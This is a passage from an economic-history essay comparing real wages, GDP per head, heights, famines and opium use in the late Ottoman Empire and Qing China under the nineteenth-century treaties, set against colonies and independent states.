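Pamuk attributes the growth mainly to farming for export and to the legal reforms that the Ottoman government introduced from 1839. The treaties may have helped exports grow, but they did not bring about the reforms. Exports rose from under 5 per cent of output to over 10 per cent. If the shares in Turkey were exactly 5 and 10 per cent, exports per head rose by 86 dollars, from 34 to 120, which is about a sixth of the increase in output per head. Exporting farmers also spent their earnings locally, so exports probably contributed more than this, but most of the growth must have come from production for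 the home market.

### Builders' pay in Istanbul

Wages give a more direct view of living standards, and Istanbul's wage records span more than four centuries. In *Real Wages and Standards of Living in the Ottoman Empire, 1489–1914*, Özmucur and Pamuk collect daily wages from more than 5,000 account books for building and repair work. The state and the pious foundations, religious charities that ran mosques and soup kitchens, kept these books. To measure what the wages could buy, Özmucur and Pamuk divide them by a price index made up mostly of foods such as flour, rice, mutton and cooking fat.

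By one estimate, unskilled real wages rose by 20 to 30 per cent from the late eighteenth to the mid-nineteenth century, and by about another 40 per cent by 1914. The averages for selected decades, with pay in 1489–90 set at 1, show a less steady rise.

| Years | Unskilled real wage |
|---|---|
| 1800–09 | 0.84 |
| 1820–29 | 1.13 |
| 1830–39 | 1.11 |
| 1840–49 | 0.99 |
| 1850–59 | 1.38 |
| 1860–69 | 0.81 |
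| 1880–89 | 0.91 |
| 1900–09 | 1.10 |
| 1910–14 | 1.30 |

The real wage of 1.38 printed for the 1850s looks wrong. Dividing the same table's average wages for the decade by its average prices gives about 0.95, though the printed figure may cover only the years for which wage records survive. The lower figure also fits better with the paper's conclusion that real wages rose by 40 per cent between the middle of the century and 1914, because a change from 1.38 to 1.30 would be a fall.

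With that correction, real wages rose until the 1820s, fell gradually to a low in the 1860s and then rose slowly until the war. This pattern explains most of the apparent conflict with Pamuk and Williamson, who found that real wages fell by 8 per cent between 1800 and 1860. They also used the pay of unskilled builders in Istanbul, but their comparison ends as the worst decade begins. In Özmucur and Pamuk's own averages, real wages were 4 per cent lower in 1860–69 than in 1800–09, but 18 per cent higher in the 1840s and 55 per cent higher in 1910–14.

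The convention of Balta Liman took effect in 1839, and the real wages of Istanbul's labourers did not return to their 1830s level until the 1890s. This is hard to reconcile with the view that free trade quickly made workers better off. Between the 1840s and the 1860s, money wages rose by about 35 per cent and prices by almost 60 per cent. Debasement of the coinage had caused most of the earlier inflation, but it cannot explain this rise in prices because the silver value of the coins was steady by the 1840s. Foreign demand for Ottoman grain may have made food more expensive, as Pamuk and Williamson's model predicts, but the Crimean War may also have done so.

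The index also leaves out cloth prices before 1860, because Özmucur and Pamuk had no good series for them. Cloth was the main good that trade made cheaper, so the real wage figures for those years miss this fall in prices. They estimate that including cloth would lower the cost of living in 1860 by only about 5 per cent relative to 1700, since poor people spent most of their money on food, and that rising rents probably cancelled this out.

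Skilled workers did better than labourers, with real wages rising by about 70 per cent between 1800–09 and 1910–14, partly because many skilled craftsmen emigrated and those who stayed could ask for more. The gap in living standards was probably larger than the difference in real wages, because basic foods rose in price faster than other goods and labourers spent a larger share of their pay on them.

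Istanbul was not necessarily typical. Over the whole period from 1490 to 1914, Özmucur and Pamuk find no lasting difference between its wages and those in other Ottoman cities. But figures in Pamuk's article on economic growth suggest that wages in the Syrian cities overtook Istanbul's late in the nineteenth century. Between the 1860s and the 1900s, a labourer's daily pay in Damascus and Aleppo doubled from about £0.05 to £0.10, while in Istanbul it rose only from £0.07 to £0.075. These are money wages, and Syrian prices may have risen too. Still, the Istanbul series could easily not reflect a rise in real wages in Damascus and Aleppo, whose weavers had suffered badly earlier in the century.

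### A family budget in Beijing

The standard work on wages in China is *Wages, prices, and living standards in China, 1738–1925* (2011), by Allen, Bassino and colleagues. They calculate a welfare ratio, which shows whether an unskilled man working full time could support a family at the lowest possible cost.

The basket for Beijing contains 179 kilograms of sorghum a year, 20 kilograms of beans, 3 kilograms of meat or fish, 3 kilograms of cooking oil, and small amounts of cloth, soap, candles, lamp oil and fuel. Sorghum was the cheapest grain in the region. The basket provides about 1,940 calories a day, and few people could have survived for long on less. A family of two adults and two small children needs three baskets.

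| Around 1750 | Grams of silver |
|---|---|
| One basket for a year | 182.6 |
| The same, with 5% added for rent | 191.7 |
| Three baskets, for a family | 575.2 |
| Pay needed per day, for 250 days' work | 2.3 |

A wage of 2.3 grams of silver a day gives a welfare ratio of one. Allen and colleagues put the wage of a Beijing labourer at 0.0897 taels a day in 1700 and assume that it then fell very slightly, in line with the national trend. This implies a wage of about 3.25 grams a day in 1750 and a welfare ratio of about 1.4. The labourer could keep his family alive and have some money left over if he found enough work, but he needed about 177 days of work a year to cover the budget.

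Around the same time, a labourer in London or Amsterdam earned about four times the cost of subsistence. London was unusually rich, but even in Oxford, a much smaller town, the ratio was between 2.5 and 3. European workers with such wages bought bread, meat and beer rather than more porridge, along with many goods other than food.

Neither the wage nor the prices in the Beijing calculation are very firm. The wage comes from a statistical analysis of 327 scattered records from all over China, which explains about two-fifths of the variation among them. The prices come largely from Sidney Gamble, an American sociologist who studied Beijing shops in the early twentieth century. Allen and colleagues extended his prices back to 1738 by assuming that shop prices for sorghum, wheat and other foods followed wholesale grain prices. They had no early prices for meat, oil or candles, so they assumed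 these followed the price of wheat. The errors would have to be enormous to close the gap with London, but they could easily hide a rise or fall of 10 or 20 per cent within China.

### The slide to the 1850s

Allen and colleagues find that real wages in Beijing kept falling in the first half of the nineteenth century and became dangerously low during the Taiping Rebellion. Wages then recovered slowly into the early twentieth century, but changed little overall in 200 years.

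The evidence for the decline comes from one business, a fuel store outside Beijing whose account books Gamble studied. Its average daily wage in silver fell from 0.041 taels in 1822 to 0.029 in 1838, before China had signed any of the treaties. The wage rose to 0.035 in 1842, the year of the Treaty of Nanjing, then fell to 0.011 in 1856 and was back up to 0.040 by 1900.

The store paid its workers in copper coins, and their daily wage rose from 81 coins in 1807 to 110 in 1856. But a tael of silver cost five times as many coins by then, largely because the government had debased the copper coinage during the rebellion. Allen and colleagues measure food prices in silver as well, so they assume that shops raised their copper prices as fast as copper lost value. If shops raised them more slowly, the silver figures overstate how much workers lost.

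The food that the store gave its workers is a bigger problem. Gamble reported that they received it on top of their pay, but the accounts do not record it. Allen and colleagues therefore use only the trend in these wages, not the level, and apply it to Beijing wages between 1820 and 1862. That exaggerates the fall, because the food did not lose value with the coinage. If the food was always worth 0.024 taels a day, roughly the price of a kilogram of millet in the mid-eighteenth century, total pay would have fallen from 0.065 taels in 1822 to 0.035 in 1856. That is a drop of 46 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for the cash alone. The 1850s were surely terrible for labourers near Beijing, but probably not quite as bad as the published series implies.

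Beijing was also not a treaty port. The Canton records cover dock labourers who worked for the Dutch East India Company in the eighteenth century and builders on union wages from 1912. For the Yangtze delta, Allen and colleagues link the pay of men who pressed cotton cloth in eighteenth-century Suzhou to that of Shanghai mill workers after 1910. Neither place has a systematic series for the years between, so no one can trace labourers' pay in a major treaty port through the decades when the treaty-port system was becoming established.

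By the early twentieth century, unskilled workers' real wages were not noticeably higher in Shanghai than in Beijing or Canton. This is surprising because Debin Ma found that output per head in the provinces around Shanghai was 55 per cent above the national average in 1933. Allen and colleagues accept that the region could have been richer by broader measures. Migrants from poorer districts may have kept unskilled wages down while mill owners, landlords and skilled workers took most of the gains.

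### China's output per head after 1840

GDP estimates cover the countryside as well as the cities and show much milder swings. Ye Ma and de Jong (2016), in *Unfolding the Turbulent Century*, put China's output per head at 550 dollars in 1840 and 545 in 1912, with a peak in the 1880s. The table gives their annual growth rates in per cent.

| | Output per head | Total output | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
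| 1840–60 | +0.11 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| 1860–80 | +0.36 | +0.24 | −0.13 |
| 1880–1900 | −0.34 | +0.07 | +0.42 |
| 1900–10 | +0.51 | +1.07 | +0.58 |

These rates would bring output per head to about 590 dollars in 1910. The 1912 figure would then reflect a sharp fall during the revolutionary years, and a comparison ending in 1910 would show a gain of about 8 per cent. The journal version, Ma and de Jong (2019), likewise finds signs of growth only from the start of the twentieth century.

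Ma and de Jong find that output per head rose by about 2.5 per cent during the Taiping Rebellion, when Beijing wages were collapsing. It rose because the population fell by more than 8 per cent while total output fell by 6 per cent, so the increase does not indicate rising welfare. The increase may not have happened, because Ma and de Jong base the area of farmland largely on estimates for 1840 and 1914, and so may have included fields that farmers abandoned during the fighting.

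Farming made up about two-thirds of the economy, and Ma and de Jong's figures for it depend on reports that provincial officials sent to Beijing twice a year. The officials scored each harvest against an ideal one, giving 100 to a bumper crop and about 75 to a normal one. Ma and de Jong multiply the yields of the 1930s by an index of these scores. The officials may have judged harvests only against those they could remember, but when Ma and de Jong allow for this, the trend hardly changes after the 1870s. A more serious failing, which they admit, is that their series misses the four-year drought that struck northern China in 1876. Such gaps could partly explain the peak in the 1880s.

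Estimates for individual provinces look gloomier. In Paul Caruana-Galizia and Ye Ma's *Chinese Regions in the Great Divergence*, most provinces became poorer between 1873 and 1918, while Jiangsu overtook the others. Passages that Batson quotes from the study put Heilongjiang in Manchuria, the richest province in 1873, at 870 dollars that year, and Jiangsu at 853 dollars in 1918. Both were about as well off as the poorest regions of Europe.

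The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Ma and de Jong's national series also falls by 10 per cent between 1873 and 1912, because 1873 was a fairly good year. The provincial figures are not independent evidence of decline, since Ye Ma worked on both studies and the provincial estimates for 1873 are projections from data for the 1910s. These estimates are more reliable for comparing provinces' wealth than for measuring how fast China was becoming poorer.

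### Was China already in decline?

In the longest series of Chinese output, the great fall in income came well before the treaties. Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021), in *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, revised their earlier figures after a critic showed that they had overstated government spending, mostly before the Qing period. The revision hardly changed their index for later years, which sets 1840 at 100.

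| | Index | Approximate dollars per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 171.9 | 1,030 |
| 1750 | 121.2 | 730 |
| 1800 | 108.3 | 650 |
| 1840 | 100 | 600 |

Output per head fell by over 40 per cent in the 140 years to 1840, when the series ends. Most of the fall came before 1750, and the decline had almost stopped by 1840. Total output grew by about three-quarters over the whole period, but the population tripled and farmland did not keep pace.

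Rawski, whose estimates for the 1910s to 1930s are more optimistic than most, rejects this account in *Weak data nullify bold claims about economic trends in Qing China* (2025). He argues that Broadberry, Guan and Li allow far too little room for error in their figures for grain, the largest part of the economy. He finds that, with plausible margins of error, the same data fit a stable or even rising supply of grain per head. Broadberry and Zhai still work from a falling trend in the Yangtze delta in *Innovation and the Great Divergence* (2025), so the dispute remains open.

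Rawski's criticism seems hard to answer where it concerns the size of the decline, since small errors in yields or population can add up to a large change over a century. For the treaty period, the dispute matters mainly because it affects the counterfactual. If incomes had been falling for over a century and then levelled off after 1840, China did slightly better under the treaties than its earlier trend would suggest, whereas if they had been steady all along, that trend continued. In either case, evidence from the eighteenth century cannot show whether China would have begun to industrialize in the 1870s if it had controlled its own tariff.

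### The distance from western Europe

China's economy stagnated while other countries grew quickly, so it fell further behind. In 1840 its output per head was about 36 per cent of the western European level, assuming European income grew steadily between Pamuk's figures for 1820 and 1870. By 1912 it was about 15 per cent. Turkey's income per head rose between 1820 and 1913 but fell from 55 to 33 per cent of the western European level. Allen and colleagues conclude that most of the wage gap between China and Europe in 1913 came from Europe's advance.

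The gap between the Ottoman Empire and western Europe was much smaller in wages than in output per head. On the eve of the First World War, the real wages of unskilled builders were 2.7 times as high in London as in Istanbul, 1.9 times as high in Amsterdam and Antwerp, and 1.6 times as high in Paris. In the Maddison figures that Özmucur and Pamuk used, Britain's output per head was five times Turkey's, and France's was three times Turkey's.

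Part of the difference may come from the Ottoman records. The government and the large foundations could afford good workers, and they probably paid more than a small builder would have. The two measures also differ because output per head includes profits, rents and farm incomes. Builders in Istanbul earned slightly more than those in Milan and Florence, though Italy's output per head was over twice Turkey's.

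Allen and colleagues describe Istanbul's real wages in the eighteenth century as no higher than China's, but other estimates suggest they were higher. Özmucur and Pamuk estimate that pay in Istanbul was between half and two-thirds of the level in the leading cities of north-western Europe before the Industrial Revolution. Based on the welfare ratios for 1750, a Beijing labourer earned only about a third as much as a Londoner. The two studies use different baskets, so the comparison is rough, but it agrees with the GDP estimates, in which Turkey was richer than China throughout.

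### Builders and farm families

Allen and colleagues defend using city wages by pointing to migration. The men who pressed cloth in Suzhou came from poor districts to the north, and Gamble found that wages in Beijing and the nearby countryside were closely linked. Hired labour was common in villages too. In Wuxi county in the 1930s, 30 to 50 per cent of rural households hired day labourers in the busiest seasons. Families who lived mainly on such work had incomes about 20 per cent below the county average, so labourers were poor but not a tiny group at the bottom.

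City wages may therefore have followed the same trend as village wages, but they were much higher. A building labourer outside the big cities in the eighteenth-century Yangtze delta earned about 0.046 taels a day, roughly half the Beijing wage. Even at Beijing's prices, that gives a welfare ratio of only 0.73, so he could not support a family by himself. Most such labourers did not try to support one alone.

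Estimates by Pomeranz and the historian Li Bozhong show how these families managed. A farm labourer in the delta earned about 12 taels in a full year, while a woman who spun and wove cotton for 200 days earned 14.6. Allen and colleagues put the cost of keeping a family there at 22.6 taels, so husband and wife together earned 1.18 times what they needed. (That budget is some 45 per cent higher than the one for Beijing, although their article describes living costs in the two places as similar. At the Beijing cost the ratio would be 1.7.)

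At the higher cost, losing a quarter of the woman's earnings would have left the couple barely at subsistence. Factory yarn put this kind of income at risk, but losing it would not have changed a builder's daily wage in Beijing.

In the Ottoman Empire, wages in the capital and farm incomes could move in opposite directions. Higher wheat prices made a builder in Istanbul poorer, because he had to buy his bread, while a peasant near a port who owned his land and sold grain gained from them. The 1860s were the worst decade of the century for Istanbul's labourers. They may have been a good one for wheat growers on the coast, though not for those on the Anatolian plateau, who still had no railway.

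## Did health and food security improve, and who was left out?

Adult height reflects some of the harm from hunger and illness that wages and output per head do not measure. A child's body uses food first to stay alive, fight infection and work, and grows with what remains. Children who eat too little, or lose nourishment to repeated fevers and diarrhoea, therefore tend to become shorter adults. The first few years matter most, so historians group heights by year of birth.

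Genes explain much of the difference in height between two individuals, but they change too slowly to explain why a whole population becomes taller or shorter within a generation. A more serious problem is that the mix of people in the records may change. Suppose men from better-off villages average 166 centimetres and men from poor ones 163. If the better-off make up 70 per cent of emigrants in one decade and 30 per cent in the next, the average falls from 165.1 to 163.9, although nobody's diet has changed. Records from a volunteer army can even show a change in the wrong direction, because taller, better-fed men enlist when civilian jobs are scarce.

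### Heights in the Middle East

The Ottoman army recorded its recruits' heights only as tall, middle or short. Stegl and Baten's *Tall and Shrinking Muslims, Short and Growing Europeans* instead uses mostly anthropologists' surveys, which cover 47,797 men from eight countries. Almost 29,000 of them were Turks in a 1937 survey, for which the statistical office helped decide how many men to measure in each district.

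| Turkish men born in the | Average height (cm) | Men measured (rounded above 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1850s | 168.8 | 39 |
| 1860s | 168.9 | 63 |
| 1870s | 168.3 | 37 |
| 1880s | 167.4 | 4,400 |
| 1890s | 168.4 | 5,100 |
| 1900s | 168.4 | 7,000 |
| 1910s | 167.7 | 12,500 |

The dip in the 1880s probably reflects age, since most of these men were over 50 and people have lost about a centimetre by that age. Some of the youngest men may still have been growing. Heights were therefore flat from the 1880s to the 1910s, although output per head was rising before the war. The slight fall before 1880 is based on 139 men, too few to rule out chance. The survey also missed everyone who had died or left by 1937, including most of the Armenians and Greeks born in Anatolia in the same decades.

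Stegl and Baten find that Middle Eastern men born in the 1850s and 1860s were over a centimetre taller than men in nearly all their samples from Germany, northern Italy and the Czech lands. This lead was gone among men born in the 1870s and 1880s. They cite an estimate that one centimetre of height corresponds to about 1.2 years of life expectancy, so the difference would matter. But the test uses only men with individual records, just 61 for the 1850s and 208 for the 1860s by the study's own counts, all from Egypt and Turkey. It is safer to conclude that Europeans later grew taller while Middle Eastern men did not.

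Stegl and Baten attribute the early lead in height partly to low population density, which limited disease, and partly to herding. Milk and offal spoiled too quickly to travel far, so herders consumed them while European factory workers went without. In Iraq, desert men were 1.25 centimetres taller than other rural men. But the decline of herding cannot explain much of the later trend. Nomads fell from 35 per cent of Iraq's population in 1867 to 5 per cent in 1947, which would have lowered average height by only about 0.4 centimetres.

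Height records from Egypt, which was still formally Ottoman, suggest that peasant families benefited from an export boom but soon lost those gains. In the delta province of Sharqia, average height rose from 166.4 centimetres for men born in the 1850s to 167.1 for those born in the 1860s, when the American Civil War made Egyptian cotton very valuable. It fell to 165.5 for men born in the 1870s, as export prices dropped and taxes rose. The dates are approximate because the surveys reported group averages.

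Heights are less informative about diseases that kill quickly. Plague had repeatedly devastated Ottoman cities, but it almost disappeared from Anatolia in the 1840s, after the government introduced quarantines in 1838. European delegates sat on the board that ran them. Historians still debate how much quarantine contributed, but the decline of plague was one of the century's largest gains in health.

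### Shorter men in southern China

Baten, Ma and colleagues (2009), in *Evolution of Living Standards and Human Capital in China in 18-20th Century*, combine several groups of men, most of them from Guangdong, the province around Canton. The largest group is 15,722 migrants whom the anthropologist Bernhard Hagen measured in Indonesia in the 1880s, though the analysis excludes those under 23 or over 50. The others include 1,472 prisoners in the United States, 1,492 prisoners in Australia, 3,692 other migrants to Australia, and railway workers in southern China.

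The groups differ in height, as expected from how each was selected. Contract labourers in Indonesia were the shortest, followed by prisoners, while migrants who had paid for their own passage to Australia or America were among the tallest. The trends are similar across the groups, however. Heights were stable for men born up to the 1830s or 1840s and then fell. They levelled off for births in the 1860s and 1870s, fell again into the 1880s or 1890s, and recovered in the early twentieth century. Baten and colleagues chart these changes but do not state the total fall.

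Their combined series has no observations for the 1840s, when the first treaty ports opened. It fills the gap with a straight line between Australian prisoners born before 1840 and migrants born after 1850. Taiwan provides a check, because Japanese officials later measured people there who had grown up under Qing rule. These people's heights fell in the same two stages. The Taiwanese records also include women, whom the other samples leave out, and women's heights followed almost the same path as men's.

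Southern Chinese men born around 1850 averaged about 164 centimetres, taller than men in seven of 36 European countries. By 1890 only the Portuguese were shorter. (The working paper says that all the other Europeans were shorter by then, but its argument requires "taller".)

The long decline is surprising because other measures recovered after the Taiping Rebellion ended in 1864. Beijing wages rose, and so did basic numeracy, which Baten and colleagues infer from the ages people reported. People who do not know their exact age tend to round it to a multiple of five. About 34 per cent of the ages reported by Chinese born in the 1840s ended in 0 or 5, when 20 per cent would be normal. The excess had disappeared among those born in the 1890s.

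Part of the explanation may be regional, since Beijing is some 1,900 kilometres from Canton. Canton lost trade to Shanghai after 1842, and a rebellion linked to the Taiping movement devastated Guangdong in the 1850s. Cattle plague may also have killed oxen and buffalo used for ploughing. The height series cannot separate these causes, but it shows that people around China's oldest port for Western trade did not become better nourished during the first half-century of the treaties.

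### Famine in north China, 1876–79

Height samples leave out people who died in childhood, and famine killed many children. China's worst famine of the century followed a drought across five northern provinces with about 108 million people. Edgerton-Tarpley's *North China famine, 1876-79* puts the death toll at 9.5 to 13 million, or 9 to 12 per cent of the provinces' population.

The death toll is most uncertain for Shanxi, the province at the centre of the disaster. Foreign relief workers estimated 5.5 million deaths there, while the provincial gazetteer put the figure at 10 million or more. A recent study of local records finds that the population fell from 17.2 million to 9.6 million between 1876 and 1880, but some of the missing 7.6 million had migrated.

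The drought came from an unusually strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that disrupted the monsoons. In the eighteenth century, the Qing state had several times kept similar droughts from causing mass starvation by moving grain out of public granaries. By the 1870s most of those reserves were gone. Relief officials in Shanxi gave 3.4 million people 10.7 million taels of silver, which was of limited use where there was little food to buy, but only about a million *shi* of grain. A *shi* weighed very roughly 75 kilograms, so each person received an average of about 22 kilograms, enough for perhaps six weeks.

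The government also cancelled more than 18 million taels of taxes, which helped landholders but could not feed the starving. Direct aid from the central government came to just over 5 million taels, while the campaign to reconquer Xinjiang in the far north-west cost 52.3 million between 1875 and 1881. The treaty-port system had enabled the state to borrow, and in 1877, the worst year of the drought, the court borrowed 5 million taels from HSBC for that campaign, secured on customs revenue.

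Mike Davis, an American writer on famine and empire, blames the forced opening of China for the collapse of famine relief, arguing that the state's capacity to feed its people declined as foreign pressure grew. But the granaries began to decline in the 1790s, decades before the forced opening, which weakens part of his argument. China had also paid off the indemnities of 1842 and 1860, about 31 million taels, well before the drought. Suppressing the White Lotus Rebellion of 1796–1804 had cost around 100 million taels, and the mid-century rebellions damaged the treasury far more than the indemnities.

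Foreign pressure still mattered in the 1870s. Russia had occupied part of Xinjiang in 1871 and Japan had landed troops on Taiwan in 1874, so powerful officials wanted to spend scarce money on frontier and coastal defence. Others put famine relief first, and a weak court wavered between them. Davis's case would be much stronger if the opening of the ports also made the Taiping Rebellion more likely, but nobody has been able to measure that connection.

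Trade brought grain by steamer as far as the port of Tianjin. The British consul there described it piling up on the wharves because carts and pack animals could not take it over the mountains to Shanxi fast enough. A railway would have saved many lives, but there was none, partly because the Qing court itself resisted railways.

Foreign donors gave much less than Chinese philanthropists. The relief committee in Shanghai distributed 204,560 taels, mainly through missionaries, while philanthropists in the lower Yangtze raised over a million. Shanghai's new Chinese-language newspapers helped to organize the philanthropists' effort. These totals omit food that villagers gave one another, which is the subject of *Decentring international and institutional famine relief in late nineteenth-century China*.

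Severe drought returned to the north in 1920. This time railways carried grain inland, Chinese and foreign organizations acted sooner, and fewer people died, about 500,000. But the improvement was fragile, and another famine at the end of the decade killed several million people, mostly in north-western provinces that had rival armies and few railways.

### Famine in central Anatolia, 1873–75

Drought ruined the 1873 harvest on the Anatolian plateau, and heavy snow then cut villages off from the towns for months. Many families had only seed saved for sowing, and by spring they had no food left. *British Views on the Indian and Ottoman Famines* (Ertem 2015) cites contemporary estimates of 100,000 to 250,000 deaths. *Sick Men of Asia Minor in an Ailing Empire* (Ertem 2012) puts the toll at 150,000 or more. *Famine and Childhood* (Çapar 2024) describes families who traded children for bread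 or abandoned them on the road, and children who ended up in domestic servitude.

The Ottoman government cancelled some taxes, moved grain from districts with a surplus and controlled bread prices, but it did not organize relief on the scale the disaster required. Debt payments were taking more than half of its revenue. A Turkish thesis on the famine, *1873-1875 Orta Anadolu kıtlığı*, also attributes the escalation from bad weather to mass death to weak transport, administration and finances.

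Wordsworth, who compares Victorian responses to the Anatolian famine and one in Bengal, argues that high taxes and farming for export had already weakened the peasants. Taxes certainly had, but the point about exports is less convincing for the plateau. It still had no railway to carry its wheat to the ports, and its people suffered more from lack of access to markets than from dependence on them.

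Better transport did not guarantee food either. During the scarcities of 1888–93, grain that officials had collected as tax was sometimes sent out of famine districts to cover payments on the foreign debt. Railways could bring wheat to hungry people or take it away, depending on whether those people could afford to buy it.

American Protestant missionaries already living in the region fed thousands of people. British donors were slower, and at least 100,000 people had died by the time the Asia Minor Famine Relief Fund met in London in June 1875 to seek more subscriptions. According to Ertem, speakers at the meeting appealed to both Christian charity and Britain's trade with the region.

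### Opium and the gains from trade

Economists usually count a purchase as a gain to the buyer. If the price of a bolt of cloth falls from 10 to 8 and a family still buys five, it has 10 more to spend on other things. This calculation assumes that buying a good one year does not create a need for it the next. Opium can create such a need, because a dependent smoker pays partly to avoid withdrawal. The calculation also treats the household as one person, although a wife and children could lose food money to a habit they had not chosen. A fall in the price of opium could therefore increase trade, and the apparent gains from it, while making families poorer.

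This matters for any estimate of what China gained from trade, because opium made up about two-fifths of its recorded imports by value in 1880. The import figures below are approximate, and the figures for Chinese production are much less certain.

| | Imports (tonnes a year) | Chinese production (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1810s | 300 | small |
| 1838–39 | 2,500 | unknown |
| About 1880 | 6,000 | unknown, probably larger than imports |
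| 1905–06 | 3,300 | 23,000–35,000 |

Opium was still illegal when imports reached 2,500 tonnes. The government legalized the trade in 1858, under British pressure, and Chinese farmers then planted far more poppies. By 1906 they grew about nine-tenths of the country's opium. Foreign merchants had done much to spread the habit, but by then stopping the merchants would not have ended it. In 1907 Britain agreed to reduce Indian exports as long as China reduced its own crop, and the Qing government cut cultivation sharply within a few years. This suggests that the treaties had prevented a policy the state could carry out, at least for a time. Poppy growing revived under the warlords.

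Estimates of the number of opium smokers differ widely because they depend on how much each person is assumed to have smoked. Robert Hart, the British head of the customs service, calculated in 1881 that imports supplied about a million people. He assumed that boiling removed 30 per cent of the weight and that an average smoker used three mace a day, or roughly 11 grams. Applied to the total supply in 1906, his method gives about 4 to 7 million smokers. If the average was one mace, the same opium would have supplied 13 to 20 million. The historian Jonathan Spence thought that around 1890 some 40 million people, a tenth of the population, smoked opium and that perhaps 15 million of them were addicted.

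Historians also disagree about how much harm typical opium use did. Richard Newman argued in 1995 that most smokers were light or occasional users. In a 2004 book, Frank Dikötter, Lars Laamann and Zhou Xun went further, arguing that opium rarely damaged health or shortened lives, that it relieved pain and dysentery, and that prohibition pushed people towards morphine and heroin. Kathleen Lodwick, a historian of the anti-opium movement, gave more weight to missionary doctors who described patients ruined by the drug. Those doctors saw the worst cases, so their accounts exaggerate the average harm, but there could still have been millions of such cases.

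Even a moderate opium habit was expensive for the poor, though a rich merchant could keep one up for decades and still feed his children. At 300 taels a picul (about 60 kilograms), a plausible price for Chinese opium in the 1890s, one mace a day would have cost about 0.027 taels, or some 30 per cent of the 0.09 taels that a Beijing labourer had earned in the eighteenth century. That would have used up nearly everything he had left after feeding a family.

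### Who gained?

No survey compares household incomes in the ports and the interior of either country over the treaty period. The few measurements that exist do not always show people in the ports to be better off. Unskilled workers earned no more in Shanghai than in Beijing in the early twentieth century. In the Turkish survey of 1937, the shortest men came from the Dardanelles and the Aegean coast, where foreign trade was oldest, and the tallest from central Anatolia. In Egypt, however, men from the coast were the tallest. Milk and disease probably affected these height differences at least as much as income did.

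Disease also made the ports dangerous places to live. Bubonic plague killed tens of thousands of people in Canton in 1894, then reached Hong Kong and spread by steamship to other ports. But people in the ports were much less likely to starve, since ships could bring them grain. In both great famines, losses were heaviest inland, in places that trade had barely reached.

In Istanbul, the gap between skilled and unskilled real wages widened by about a tenth from the first decade of the nineteenth century to 1910–14. China has no comparable series for skilled pay.

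Cheap yarn and cloth helped buyers and hurt hand-spinners, most of whom were women. The Yangtze delta budgets give a sense of scale. If a family spent a tenth of its 22.6 taels a year on cloth, halving the price would save it about 1.1 taels. A woman who had earned 14.6 taels from spinning and weaving would lose about 3.7 taels if those earnings fell by a quarter, more than three times what the family saved.

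Some women found other work in the silk-reeling factories of Bursa and Shanghai, which hired mostly women and girls, as did many of Shanghai's cotton mills. Daughters often got these jobs while older women lost the work they had. The factories paid cash but required long hours away from home, often in hot, damp rooms, and a widow in a distant village could not easily take such a job.

Foreign connections brought larger rewards to far fewer people. The historian Hao Yen-p'ing estimated that Chinese compradors working for foreign firms earned about 530 million taels between 1842 and 1894, or about 10 million a year. That annual sum equalled about 0.3 per cent of China's national income in the 1880s, and for much of the period it was shared among a few thousand men at most. By comparison, a farm labourer in the delta had earned about 12 taels a year.

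In the Ottoman Empire, European embassies sold certificates that gave non-Muslim merchants lower taxes and access to European law. The economist Cihan Artunç found that these were expensive, and that by the early 1800s their holders had driven other groups out of trade with Europe. This happened before the convention of 1838, so the free-trade treaties did not create the advantage. A list of Istanbul's 40 private bankers in 1912 included no Muslims. But schooling, family networks abroad and long experience in trade also helped Greek, Armenian and Jewish merchants, and how much legal protection added can't be measured because there are no income figures by religion.

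Most Ottoman Christians and Jews were farmers, craftsmen and labourers who never had a certificate and paid the same tithes as their neighbours. Armenian peasants in the east were among the poorest people in the empire. Ghazarian (2020), in *Ghost Rations*, studies three famines there between 1879 and 1894 and finds that aid institutions saved lives but also spread hardship unevenly along religious lines. He argues that this deepened the hostility behind the massacres of Armenians that began in 1894. During the First World War, the Ottoman government deported and killed most of the empire's Armenians, including merchants who had prospered under the treaties.

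## Did these populations fare better than colonies or fully independent states?

Turkey and China fell behind western Europe in the nineteenth century, but so did most of the world. Comparing them with colonies and with poor countries that set their own tariffs gives a better idea of how much semi-colonial subordination mattered.

### Twelve countries

The table below gives GDP per head in 1990 dollars. The figures for Japan, Siam (now Thailand), India, Indonesia and Mexico come from the Maddison Project, which continues Angus Maddison's international series. Bolt and van Zanden publish them in 2011 dollars, converted here by dividing by 1.59. Siam's 1913 figure is an older estimate by Maddison. The figures for Turkey, Egypt and the Balkan states come from Pamuk, and those for Iran come from Pamuk (2006), *Estimating Economic Growth in the Middle East since 1820*. China's figures come from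 Ma and de Jong, whose growth rates imply the value for 1870.

| | Political position before 1914 | Earliest figure | 1870 | About 1913 | Growth after 1870 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | Ottoman; capped tariff, foreign courts, creditor-run taxes | 680* (1820) | 880* | 1,200 | 0.7 |
| China | Capped tariff, foreign courts, foreign-run customs | 550 (1840) | 585 | 545 (1912) | −0.2 |
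| Iran | Own ruler; capped tariff and foreign courts from 1828 | 550* (1820) | 600* | 800 | 0.7 |
| Siam | Own ruler; capped tariff and foreign courts from 1855 | – | 610* | 840 | 0.8 |
| Japan | Own ruler; treaty tariff 1858–1911, foreign courts until 1899 | 905 (1850) | 995 | 1,455 (1910) | 1.0 |
| Egypt | Ottoman province; British occupation from 1882 | 600* (1820) | 750* | 1,050 | 0.8 |
| India | British colony | 595* (1850) | 535* | 700 (1910) | 0.7 |
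| Indonesia | Dutch colony | 455* (1850) | 510* | 795 (1910) | 1.1 |
| Mexico | Independent, with its own tariff | 665 (1850) | 660 | 1,410 (1910) | 1.9 |
| Greece | Independent from 1830 | – | 1,000 | 1,400–1,500 | 0.9 |
| Bulgaria | Self-governing from 1878, independent from 1908 | – | – | 1,300–1,400 | – |
| Serbia | Self-governing from 1830, independent from 1878 | – | – | 1,100–1,200 | – |

An asterisk marks regions and dates that Bolt and van Zanden give the lowest of their four quality grades, which they use for estimates based on proxies.

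Political status does not predict growth very well. Mexico grew fastest, but it had not grown between 1850 and 1870, when it was just as independent. Indonesia, a Dutch colony, grew slightly faster than Japan. Turkey, Iran, Siam, Egypt and India all grew by 0.7 or 0.8 per cent a year, although Britain ruled India outright and never ruled Siam. Only China grew clearly more slowly than the colonies.

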